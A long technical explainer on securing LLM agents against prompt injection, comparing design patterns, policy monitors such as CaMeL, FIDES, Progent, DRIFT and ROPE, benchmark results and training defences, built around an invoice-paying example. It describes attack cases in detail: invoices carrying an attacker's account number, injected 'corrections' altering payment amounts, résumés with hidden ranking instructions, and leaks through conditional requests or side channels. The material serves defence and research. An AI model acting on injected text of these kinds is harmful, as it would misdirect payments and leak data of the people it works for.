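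Labels create a second difficulty, because the privileged model can't make a decision based on content it can't see. A programming agent needs to know what a bug report describes before it can fix the bug. Willison's original proposal allowed one exception, for answers that the controller can check against a fixed set of categories. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, extended this to whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which has room for an instruction. They built three agents this way:

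- A shopping agent turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model sees the median of each.
- A scheduling agent turns the other person's emails into a list of standard time slots.
- A bug-fixing agent turns a report into a category of bug and a list of file and line numbers. A planner that has not read the report drafts three repair plans. A judge that has read it returns only the number of the best plan.

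None of the injections in the paper's tests succeeded. The tests used only one prepared attack text per application, so the argument about data types is a better reason to trust the design than the test results are. But that argument applies only to injected instructions. The paper excludes attacks that merely supply false information, and a hostile bug report could still point to the wrong lines or make the judge choose the worst of the three plans.

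### Code-then-execute

Instead of a list of steps, the privileged model can write a short program, which ordinary software then runs. The program can call tools and can also call quarantined models to process untrusted text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL is a full implementation, with added checks on where each value came from. For the invoice assistant, the program might look like this:

```
for invoice in new_invoices():
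    supplier, number, amount = extract(invoice)   # a model without tools
    account = supplier_list[supplier]             # no email can change this list
    pay(account, amount, reference=number)
```

An injection can't alter the program. Unlike a simple plan, it can repeat steps, handle conditions, and specify exactly where each value comes from. Here the account number comes from the company's list, so an attacker can't supply one.

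The attacker still influences whatever `extract` returns. If a condition in the program depends on that value, the attacker can also influence which branch runs, and Dongol proved that this alone can leak a secret. A program is more flexible than a list, but the model has to write it before seeing any of the data, so this design still can't handle an investigation that changes direction as it goes.

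### Context-minimisation

This pattern deals with a hostile request, while the others mostly deal with hostile content that the agent retrieves. The model turns the request into something narrower, such as a database query, and the software deletes the request from the model's context before the model writes its answer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model converts the request into a search for current offers. When it then writes the quote, its context contains the offers but not the instruction. The customer can still influence the search, and perhaps the answer if some of their wording survives in the query. The chatbot also can't respond to anything in the request that the query left out, such as what the customer wants the car for.

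### The invoice assistant under each pattern

| Pattern | What reads the invoices | What a hostile invoice can still change | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | An employee or conventional software | Nothing through the model | Automatic reading of invoices by the model |
| Plan-then-execute | The model that fills in the payments | The amount, and the account if the model takes it from the invoice | Steps nobody planned, such as querying an unclear bill |
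| Map-reduce | One isolated model per invoice | That invoice's supplier number, invoice number and amount | Decisions that depend on reading several documents together |
| Dual model | A model without tools | The extracted values, and any summary that the employee reads | Planning that responds to what an invoice contains |
| Code-then-execute | A model without tools, called by the program | The extracted values, and any branch that depends on them | Cases that the program doesn't provide for |
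| Context-minimisation | A model that loses sight of the invoice afterwards | Whatever is in the extract that the model keeps | The invoice's wording in later steps |

Context-minimisation is the weakest fit because the employee's request is not the threat. The company could still use the idea by deleting each invoice from the context once the assistant has extracted the figures. The action-selector is the safest, but it leaves most of the job to someone else.

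A sensible design would combine map-reduce with a program to separate reading invoices from paying them. A stranger who sends a fake invoice can then, at worst, cause a payment to a genuine supplier. No pattern protects the amount, because it has to come from the invoice. The company needs to check the amount against a record the supplier can't change, such as the company's own purchase order.

### Why a fixed sequence does not protect the values

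Plan-then-execute would not, by itself, have protected the account number. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that remembers things from one day to the next. On Monday, a user asks it to fetch a supplier's invoice and keep the details, and the invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. The agent takes exactly the steps the user wanted, but the payment goes to the attacker. This works even if the invoice contains no instructions.

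The amount of a payment is just as vulnerable to injected text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. Injected text, disguised as a correction to the transaction, gives a different total. The agent then calls the right function and pays the right person, but sends the wrong amount.

Some evidence suggests that models are worse at resisting small changes like these than obvious hijacks. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with injections designed to produce something close to the correct result but with an error or a harmful addition. For every model, these attacks succeeded in a larger share of test cases than a standard set of attacks with unrelated goals. Each case allowed three attempts. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist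 injection, the success rate rose from 3.2% under the standard attacks to 36.7% when the attacker wanted an incorrect result. The study did not test agents with fixed plans. But a fixed plan stops attacks that abandon the user's task and does much less against those that stay close to it, so the study's results are a reason not to rely on the model to notice a wrong value.

Protecting the values as well can reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. Girrens and Wang tested two versions of their own system, SPA, on AgentDojo. Both versions wrote a complete plan in advance and kept tool results away from the planner. With the plan alone, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, all in the banking suite, and the agent completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks. When SPA also refused to use untrusted values in actions that required trusted ones, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of ordinary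 tasks. The extra rule stopped about half of all runs before they started, usually because a legitimate task needed a value from an untrusted source.

The 4 successes in 949 probably make the plan alone look better than it is. AgentDojo's standard attack spells out the tool calls the attacker wants, which a fixed plan blocks. The test has few cases like an invoice with the wrong account number. The fall in utility is specific to one small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and to a rule applied to whole tool results. A rule that covered only the account number would interfere with fewer tasks.

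The company should therefore consider each argument of every consequential tool call separately. The planner can take some arguments from the employee's request and write them into the plan. Ordinary code can look up others in a record that outsiders can't edit. Any that remain, such as the amount, need a limit, a comparison check or human review.

### Combining patterns: two of the paper's case studies

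Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications. One is an assistant that screens job applicants. A résumé might contain hidden instructions to rank it first or to reject everyone who worked for a certain company. They use map-reduce for the ranking. A model given only the job requirements writes the criteria, isolated models reduce each résumé to fields such as years of experience, and a final step sorts the results.

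This gives the recruiter a ranking but no explanation of it, which the dual-model pattern adds. The privileged model writes a sentence with blanks, such as "The best candidate has ___ more years of experience than the others," and a program to calculate the missing numbers. Quarantined models read each résumé and supply the figures the program needs. The privileged model never reads a résumé, so an applicant can't make it insult a rival.

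Applicants can still exaggerate their own figures, though the paper points out that they could improve their ranking anyway by sending a more impressive résumé. This comparison makes the design look slightly better than it is, because a recruiter can see a false claim on the page and ask about it at interview, whereas a hidden claim affects the ranking without anybody reading it. It would help if the assistant showed which passage supports each figure, as the paper suggests.

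In another case, a medical chatbot takes a patient's description of their symptoms and searches a database, or asks a doctor if the search finds nothing. It then explains the diagnosis in plain language. The worry is a patient who manipulates that explanation so that the service appears to have said something false or offensive. The paper improves the design in three steps:

1. The software deletes the patient's message before the model writes the explanation. The model's own summary of the symptoms stays in the context, and an injection might survive in it.
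2. The software deletes the summary too. The explanation is now safe from the patient's text, but can't refer to anything the patient said.
3. The summary stays, but in the form of fixed fields with no free text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that the last version prevents an injection in the summary. A patient can still report symptoms they don't have, as they could in a telephone consultation. The design works because symptoms fit reasonably well into a form. It would suit a chatbot for legal advice or bereavement much less well.

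### Does the paper concede a weakness in eight of its ten cases?

According to a count published in August 2026 by Ben Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection* includes a remaining weakness in its own assessment of the "most constrained design" in eight of the ten cases. His count doesn't quite match the paper.

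Six of the eight hold up: the database agent, the email assistant, the customer-service chatbot, the product recommender, the résumé screener, and a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their leaflets. Some of these weaknesses are mild. According to the paper, a crafted message to the customer-service chatbot might match the wrong permitted request, but all the permitted requests are presumably safe.

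The other two are doubtful. For the assistant that organises files, Hirschberg cites the map-reduce design, in which a hostile file can still cause itself to be moved to the wrong place. But the most constrained design in that case is the action-selector, which the paper calls "trivially immune". For the booking assistant, Hirschberg cites a design outside the six patterns that only limits the agent to the user's own access rights. Hirschberg acknowledges that the paper gives no security verdict on its dual-model design for that case.

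The count also errs in the other direction. Hirschberg treats the programming agent as one of two cases with no real weakness left. In that design, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a bare description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The paper says only that an injection is unlikely to survive this conversion. Willison doubts that the limit is strict enough, because a 30-character function name can still read like an order to delete files.

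Hirschberg is right that the patterns restrict which tool an agent calls much more than what it passes to the tool. The claim that none of the six restricts the arguments at all is too strong, because a plan can fix the recipient of an email and map-reduce can require that an answer be a number. ARMO sells software that monitors running agents for unusual behaviour, so it has a commercial interest in how much the patterns leave unprotected.

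### Choosing a pattern

The safest approach is to start with the design that gives the model the least freedom and move on only when the task demands it. A developer can work through these questions in order:

1. Can the model do the job by choosing from a fixed list, without reading the results? Use an action-selector.
2. Can a model judge each document separately and answer with a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list? Use map-reduce, and let ordinary code act on the answers.
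3. Does the task only move text from one place to another, for instance from an email to the user's screen? Use the dual-model pattern with labels.
4. Does the task need several steps that the model can work out from the request alone? Use a plan, or a program if there are loops and conditions, and take sensitive values from trusted records.
5. Does the next step depend on what a document contains? See whether a few numbers or fixed choices can convey enough, as in the bug-fixing agent that Jacob and colleagues built.

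If the people making requests might be hostile, context-minimisation can be added to any of these patterns. Many applications will need different patterns for different tasks, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect no single pattern to be enough for every threat.

A general-purpose agent accepts any request and decides what to do next based on whatever it reads. Some tasks require this. A researcher's assistant has to follow up references it didn't know about, and an engineer's assistant has to read an error message before it can look for the cause. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection with the current kind of language model. They advise developers to build agents for particular applications instead.

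*Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a compromise between usefulness and security. One agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent, which acts without seeing the material. The developer sets how much the hints may contain, and allowing more makes the system more useful but less secure. In tests that included programming tasks and AgentDojo, the design greatly reduced successful attacks and preserved much of the original agent's usefulness. But an attacker may still influence the hints, and the paper offers no formal guarantee. A company that still wants a general-purpose agent will have to rely on a sandbox and tightly limited accounts.

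## Enforcing rules on tool calls and data flows

The program sketched earlier for the invoice assistant takes each account number from the company's supplier list. But a model writes that program, and on another run the program might take the number from the invoice instead. The company therefore needs a check at the moment of payment that works no matter what program the model writes. Several research systems provide such a check.

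### Ideas from older computer security

Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems reuse ideas from the 1970s. One is the reference monitor, which J. P. Anderson described in 1972. This component must check every access against a policy, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, it sits between the model and the tools. Ordinary code can check tool calls because they are structured, but it can't check the model's reasoning in the same way.

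Least privilege, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. An agent's job changes with every request. The request "email Alice an update" requires sending an email, but sending one is suspicious when the user asked for a summary of unread mail.

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data moves. An integrity label records who could have written something, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rule for combining two pieces of data:

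- The possible writers of the result are everyone who could have written either piece (the union of the two sets).
- The permitted readers are only those who may read both (the intersection).

Suppose an assistant combines a supplier's invoice with a payroll file that only the finance staff may read. The supplier could have influenced the result, but only the finance staff may see it. Many systems reduce integrity to two levels, trusted and untrusted.

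In 1977 K. J. Biba proposed an integrity rule under which a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level and may no longer change anything at a higher level. For an agent, this means untrusted text may not authorise a consequential action. Taken literally, the rule would stop the invoice assistant from paying anything once it had read an invoice. The systems that follow are designed to keep most of Biba's protection while still allowing useful work.

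### Labels that travel with the data: CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, Google DeepMind's version of the code-then-execute pattern, has one model write a program in a restricted form of Python from the user's request alone, and another extract values from untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against that tool's policy. If the call would break the policy, CaMeL can ask the user to confirm it, according to *PolicySniff* (2026).

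*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) re-created the mechanism in a small formal language, with a policy that an email's subject and body must both be trusted. It concludes that, under this policy, changes to untrusted data can't affect the subject or body of any email the agent sends. The policy also prevents the agent from emailing anyone a summary of a web page.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL also prevents the program from defining its own functions or calling functions recursively. The paper's own system, TACIT, needs no special interpreter because the standard Scala 3 compiler checks the agent's code before it runs.

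FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the model has read so far, FIDES stores it in a variable that the model can pass on without reading, as in the dual-model pattern. If the user asks to have their latest three emails sent as a Slack message, the model can choose the recipient and the tool before it reads any email text.

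Two rules then apply to tool calls:

- A consequential call may run only if the model chose it without having read untrusted data.
- A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who will receive the data may read it.

The developer can also set rules for individual arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message.

Some tasks depend on what a document contains. To create a calendar entry for any meeting request in a user's email, for example, the model has to determine whether there is one. FIDES lets it query an isolated model whose output is restricted to yes or no. The label on the answer records this restriction, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer derived from untrusted data while still refusing free text. A second query can then extract the meeting's details into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading.

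### Rules for each tool call: Progent and DRIFT

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses explicit rules instead of labels. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the call's arguments. The software checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. It returns the reason for a block to the agent, so that the agent can try something else.

A model writes the first policy from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email, this policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading other messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes narrowing the policy to allow posts only to that account.

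An attacker could try to get extra permissions by planting text that leads the model to propose them. Progent therefore checks each policy change with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values could satisfy a logical formula. The solver looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. The change takes effect automatically only if no such call exists, and any other change needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an injection controls what the model proposes.

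The developer can set Progent to refuse all expansions, accept them all, or require a person's approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on models. Before the agent reads anything, a planner writes the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. If the agent departs from this plan, DRIFT always permits calls to tools that only read. For calls to tools that change data or contact outsiders, a model judges whether the call fits the user's intent, and if it doesn't, the system asks the user. Another model checks each tool result for instructions that conflict with the user's request, and ordinary code masks them.

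Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes, using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. Attack success here is the share of test cases:

| Parts in use | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and judge | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Planner, judge and masking | 57.3% | 1.4% |
| Masking only | 61.5% | 9.0% |

The fixed plan blocked most attacks but also many legitimate tasks. Letting a model approve departures from the plan restored most of those tasks but more than doubled the attack success rate. Masking lowered that rate again, so the best result depends on a detector. Automatically allowing read operations is also risky if they include a tool that opens web pages, because a URL can carry stolen data.

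### Tracing an argument to its source: ROPE

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *ROPE* that a rule written before the agent starts work often can't contain the right value. If a user asks the agent to reply to Lily, for example, her address may be in an email the agent hasn't read yet. ROPE therefore specifies where a value may come from instead of the value itself.

Before deployment, the developer lists every tool that changes something or sends data, and marks the arguments through which an attacker could do harm. Each of these has a default rule. ROPE recognises three trusted sources:

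- The user's request and account identity.
- Content from an authenticated sender whom the request names.
- The user's own records, such as the platform's log of past orders.

For each request, a model called the router can adjust the default rules. It reads the request and trusted account facts, but never tool output. As the agent works, ordinary code uses the platform's own data, such as a verified sender address, to record where each item came from, and ignores any claim about origin in the text itself. When the agent calls a sensitive tool, the software checks that each argument covered by a rule appears in full in a source that the rule allows.

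Rewording an injection can't change that decision, because the check never reads the injection. Rewording may still change which calls the agent attempts. A web page or file counts as untrusted even when the user names it, unless the platform can trace its content to an authenticated author.

ROPE is also stricter than DRIFT about web browsing. Its tables for the benchmarks list a page's address as a sensitive argument, so an agent can't open a link that appears only in a stranger's text.

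### One request: "pay the attached invoice"

Suppose an employee gives the invoice assistant a PDF and types "pay the attached invoice". The PDF names a supplier, Harlow Paper, and asks for £1,840 to an account ending in 8834. The company's list has a different account for Harlow, ending in 3051. A system with labels would handle the request like this:

1. The main model reads the request, but not the PDF, and plans to extract the payment details and then pay.
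2. An isolated model reads the PDF and returns the supplier, amount and account. All three inherit the PDF's untrusted label.
3. The main model proposes a payment using those values.
4. The monitor looks up the rule for payments, which requires a trusted account number. The number ending in 8834 is untrusted, so the payment stops.

At that point the values have these labels:

| Value | Source | Label |
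|---|---|---|
| The decision to pay | The employee's request | Trusted |
| Harlow Paper | The invoice | Untrusted |
| £1,840 | The invoice | Untrusted |
| Account ending 8834 | The invoice | Untrusted |

The monitor can't distinguish fraud from a real change of bank here, because Harlow's real new number would be in the same place with the same label. Ma and colleagues met this problem in a test with no attacker. A user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it according to the bill's instructions. The account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment and the agent failed the task. They point out that ROPE would have blocked an attacker's number in the same way.

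The company can handle such a payment in three ways. It can block the payment, which is safe but leaves the bill unpaid. It can ask the employee, who then needs to check the account number without relying on the invoice, such as by calling the supplier on a phone number already on file. Or it can ignore the account on the invoice and pay the one on its list.

Using the list requires an exception to the strict labelling rules. The assistant looks up account 3051 under the name "Harlow Paper", which came from the invoice, so an outsider has influenced the choice of account. A system that combines labels strictly would mark the result untrusted. The exception is reasonable because the invoice can affect only which of the company's already approved accounts is chosen. In FIDES, a policy could accept a choice from a fixed list, much as it accepts a yes or no. In ROPE, the router could select the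 rule for the user's own records, which checks whether the number is in the list, however the assistant found it.

Progent can express the same exception as a rule about values. In simplified form:

```
forbid pay when { not (account in supplier_accounts) }, fallback: ask the employee
allow  pay when { amount <= 2000 }
```

Under these rules, a payment of £1,840 to account 3051 goes through, and a payment to account 8834 goes to the employee for a decision. A payment of £3,000 to account 3051 matches neither rule, so Progent blocks it. DRIFT is harder to apply to this request because its planner must write the argument checklist before anyone has read the invoice. In one test by Ma and colleagues, DRIFT's planner guessed an email address for Lily, and the system then rejected her real address because it didn't match.

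Outsiders must not be able to edit the list. On this point, ROPE's proof requires that when a tool writes to a record that is later trusted, the check on what goes in is at least as strict as any later check on what comes out. An assistant that updates bank details from incoming emails violates this condition.

The payment amount still needs its own check against the purchase order, because ROPE's benchmark tables mark only the recipient as sensitive and the Progent rule only sets a maximum amount.

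### What the systems' authors measured

The table gives the results reported by each system's own authors, except for the CaMeL figures, which come from Narisetty and colleagues' account of them. Each pair of figures shows the result without the system, then with it. Attack success rates are percentages of test cases.

| System | Model | Benchmark | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
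| CaMeL | o3 | AgentDojo | None within its threat model, with CaMeL | 84% → 77% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 152 successes → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| Progent | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | GPT-4o | ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change |
| DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 30.7% → 1.4% | 63.6% → 57.3% |
| ROPE | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn | 49.6% → 0.3% | 46.7% → 36.7% |

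ASB is a benchmark with ten agent scenarios. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks involving code repositories, shopping and daily life. "Tasks completed" refers to tasks completed when there is no attack, although Narisetty and colleagues describe CaMeL's figures as measured under attack.

The AgentDojo results don't all come from the same version of the benchmark. Li and colleagues report 629 attack cases for DRIFT, the size of the 2024 version. But they evidently used the larger version, because their workspace attack rate of 0.54% matches 3 of its 560 workspace cases and can't be produced from the 240 in the 2024 version. FIDES was tested against 36 attacker goals, so its test must have included more than the original 27. The description of Progent's experiment and the account of CaMeL don't specify a version. Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE on the banking, Slack and travel suites, which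 have the same number of cases in both versions. On those suites, 3.7% of attacks succeeded with GPT-4o-mini.

Results depend on the agent's set-up as well as the defence, so the rows aren't a ranking. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo succeeded in 39.9% of cases in Progent's tests and 51.7% in DRIFT's.

On average over the four suites in the table, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent under no security rules. This drop is easy to miss in the FIDES paper, which emphasises that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules as FIDES. Many of the lost tasks were in banking, where the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better and raised completion in the travel suite from 41% to 68%.

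Costa and colleagues also gave FIDES nearly perfect labels by marking as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack targets. They reported no successful attacks, which shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will target. AgentDojo had recorded three successes, which Costa and colleagues rejected after inspection. Some of the benchmark's checks count an attack as successful even when the defence blocked the action, and Ma and colleagues had to correct three such checks too.

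Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with every expansion of the policy approved automatically, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore played no part in this result, which came from the model writing sensible policies. Without updates, the first policy reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

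Li and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both found that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. Many of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, which CaMeL's fixed program can't do. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent completed 6.7% of the tasks, DRIFT 18.3% and ROPE 36.7%. DRIFT's lead author and three of ROPE's five authors helped to create AgentDyn, so the benchmark probably emphasises the problem they set out to solve, though the problem is real. Depending on the model, ROPE kept between 59% and 84% of the undefended agent's completed tasks.

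The defenses also differ in how many tokens and model calls they use. Narisetty and colleagues cite 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for CaMeL as for an undefended agent. Li and colleagues measured about seven times as many total tokens for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, and about three times as many for DRIFT and Progent. When Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent on a small open-weight model, it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

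Nearly all these results come from static attacks, and the few independent tests with adaptive attackers are a separate matter.

### What a correct policy leaves open

If the labels and policy are correct, these systems can guarantee that certain values never reach certain arguments, but not that the agent acts sensibly. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were hidden in variables. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without checking further. This didn't break any rules because the agent had read only trusted data.

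Information can also leak without appearing in a tool call's arguments. Suppose an agent opens a certain web page only if a private document mentions a merger. The address contains nothing secret, but the site's owner can tell whether the document mentions a merger by whether the request arrives. An error can leak information in a similar way if it stops the program before a step that an outsider can see. The CaMeL paper demonstrates both kinds of leak against CaMeL itself. The system's strict mode also tracks how conditions influence later actions, which prevents the leaks in the paper's examples.

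FIDES doesn't track these indirect leaks. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking them would amount to forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private. Their model also leaves out timing. *PolicySniff* investigates how an attacker can infer the state of an agent's policy from the agent's activity on a shared graphics processor. A check on tool calls would miss this leak because the attack doesn't require the agent to make a tool call that the attacker can observe.

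Labels can be wrong from the start. All these systems trust the user's request, even though it may contain text pasted from elsewhere. If the employee copies the invoice's text into the chat box, the attacker's account number becomes part of a trusted message, and ROPE would accept it as coming from the user. The same happens if the application silently adds an attachment's text to the user's message, so attachments need their own labels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt among the gaps to close before companies deploy CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

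Authentication has a similar limit. If a criminal has taken over a supplier's mailbox, a rule that accepts values from that supplier will accept the criminal's account number.

Policies that a model writes can be wrong even when no attacker has influenced the model. Ma and colleagues tried four models as ROPE's router over the 60 AgentDyn tasks:

| Router | Default rules it loosened | Attack success |
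|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67 | 5.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 1.6% |

These models misjudged what the request required, though none of them had read an injection. When the router could tighten the default rules but not loosen them, no attack succeeded with any of the four. With the cheaper routers, however, the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of ordinary tasks, so a company that protects itself this way against a weak policy writer will get less work from the agent.

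*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could lead Progent's model to relax its rules. The solver guards against this only if whoever approves expanded permissions is willing to refuse them. Approving every request, whether manually or through an automatic setting, removes the guarantee.

Finally, an attacker can do harm through text alone. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 static attacks that succeeded against ROPE across both benchmarks and every model. In 23 of them, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel to the user without a tool call. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link in a message to the colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let untrusted content alone determine a sensitive value.

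### Adding these systems to an existing agent

Progent is the easiest of the five to add. Developers can include it as a library, as Shi and colleagues did with the common agent toolkits LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Users who can't change an agent's code can route its connections through a Progent proxy, as the researchers did with the programming agent OpenHands. But the proxy can't intercept calls to tools built into the agent, so it fails the requirement that a reference monitor check every access. The library can cover those tools too.

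DRIFT and ROPE can also be built around an existing model, but they need more from the surrounding software. DRIFT has to inspect tool results before the agent reads them. ROPE needs to know the origin of everything the agent reads, down to the individual email or record. Many platforms hold some of this information, but not all of it is available when the agent calls a tool.

FIDES requires a new planning loop, and CaMeL requires rebuilding the agent around programs and a special interpreter, so both make more sense for a new application than for one already in use.

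A company whose agent can take only one dangerous action may not need any of these systems. For the invoice assistant, a few lines of ordinary code inside the payment function could check the account and the amount. The research systems become more useful as an agent gains tools and its requests become too varied to cover with handwritten rules.

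## Making the model less likely to follow injected instructions

Rules on tool calls can't stop an injection that gets the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel, because the agent makes no tool call. They also can't stop a false summary, or a payment of the wrong amount that is under the payment limit. In these cases the outcome depends on whether the model follows the injected text, so making it less likely to do so still helps.

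Developers can make a model more resistant to injected instructions through the prompt. Training can also help, but the model's maker does most of it, so most companies get that protection by choosing one model over another.

### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to help a model tell which text came from outside:

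- **Delimiting:** the software puts markers before and after the untrusted text, and the prompt tells the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker who guesses the end marker can forge it, so the software should choose a new random one each time.
- **Datamarking:** the software replaces every space in the untrusted text with an unusual character, so that "invoice from Harlow Paper" becomes "invoice^from^Harlow^Paper". The signal runs through the whole passage, which leaves no end marker to forge.
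- **Encoding:** the software converts the text into a code such as base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits. The model has to decode it to do the task, and the encoded passage looks nothing like the user's request.

On OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, the technique reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%. Encoding worked best, but weaker models made mistakes decoding the text, so it suited only the more capable ones.

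Another method repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Models tend to give weight to the end of their input, which in an agent's loop is often a tool result that an attacker may have written. In the original AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, repetition reduced attack success from 58% to 28% of test cases. With no attack present, the agent also completed 86% of its tasks, up from 69%, probably because the reminder kept it focused on the user's request. Few defences improve performance on ordinary tasks, and this one adds only a few tokens.

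The simplest method is to state in the system prompt that tool results are information, not instructions. This reminder is hard to word well, because users sometimes want the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list in an email. A reminder that forbids this makes the agent less useful, and one that allows it "when appropriate" leaves the decision to the model.

None of these methods forces the model to treat untrusted text only as data, the way a parameterised query forces a database to. A language model reads the markers, the reminder and the injection as one sequence of tokens, and all of them affect what it writes next. Encoding the text doesn't solve this, since a model that can decode an invoice well enough to summarise it can also decode an instruction hidden in it. The published scores also come from tests with fixed attack texts, and later attackers who adapted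 to these defences did much better.

### Training a model to rank its sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then text from tools. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones.

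The team made two kinds of training example. For instructions that agree, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts at different levels, then trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction in a tool result as a conflict, which is simple but also trains the model to ignore the to-do list.

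They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples, first training it to imitate the desired answers and then using reinforcement learning. Their largest reported gain, 63%, was in resistance to system prompt extraction, a direct attack. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training included none. The model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks.

The ranking depends on the model correctly identifying each passage's level. Ye and colleagues' finding about role tags is therefore a problem for this method, because a model that mistakes a tool result for its own reasoning will give it the wrong rank.

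### StruQ: a reserved channel for data

StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), comes closer to a parameterised query. Ordinary software, which they call the secure front end, builds each prompt from an instruction and some data, separated by reserved tokens. It deletes those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary.

The model still has to learn what the boundary means. The researchers started with models not yet trained to follow instructions and trained them on a public set of requests and answers. They left about half the examples unchanged. In the rest, they inserted an instruction from another example into the data, sometimes after text that imitated the end of one answer and the start of a new request. The correct answer always responded only to the real instruction. Training used the usual objective of raising the probability of each correct answer.

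The front end guarantees that the reserved tokens appear only where the application put them, but not that the model will ignore instructions in the data. The model learns to do that in training, and what it learns can fail on text unlike the training examples. In StruQ's own tests on a small Llama model, hand-written attacks almost never worked. An automated attack that used access to the model's internals to search for effective strings of tokens still succeeded in 58% of cases, down from 97% without the defence.

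### SecAlign: preferred and rejected answers

StruQ's training shows the model only what to do. SecAlign, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), also shows it what not to do, by pairing each poisoned prompt with a good answer and a bad one. An example could look like this:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | State who sent this invoice and how much they want |
| Data | An invoice from Harlow Paper for £1,840, with an added question about the capital of Norway |
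| Preferred answer | Harlow Paper, £1,840 |
| Rejected answer | Oslo |

Nobody has to write or label these pairs by hand. The added question comes from another example in the dataset, and so does the rejected answer. The researchers then train the model with direct preference optimisation, which minimises this quantity:

```
loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(good) / p₀(good) ) − log( p(bad) / p₀(bad) ) ] )
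```

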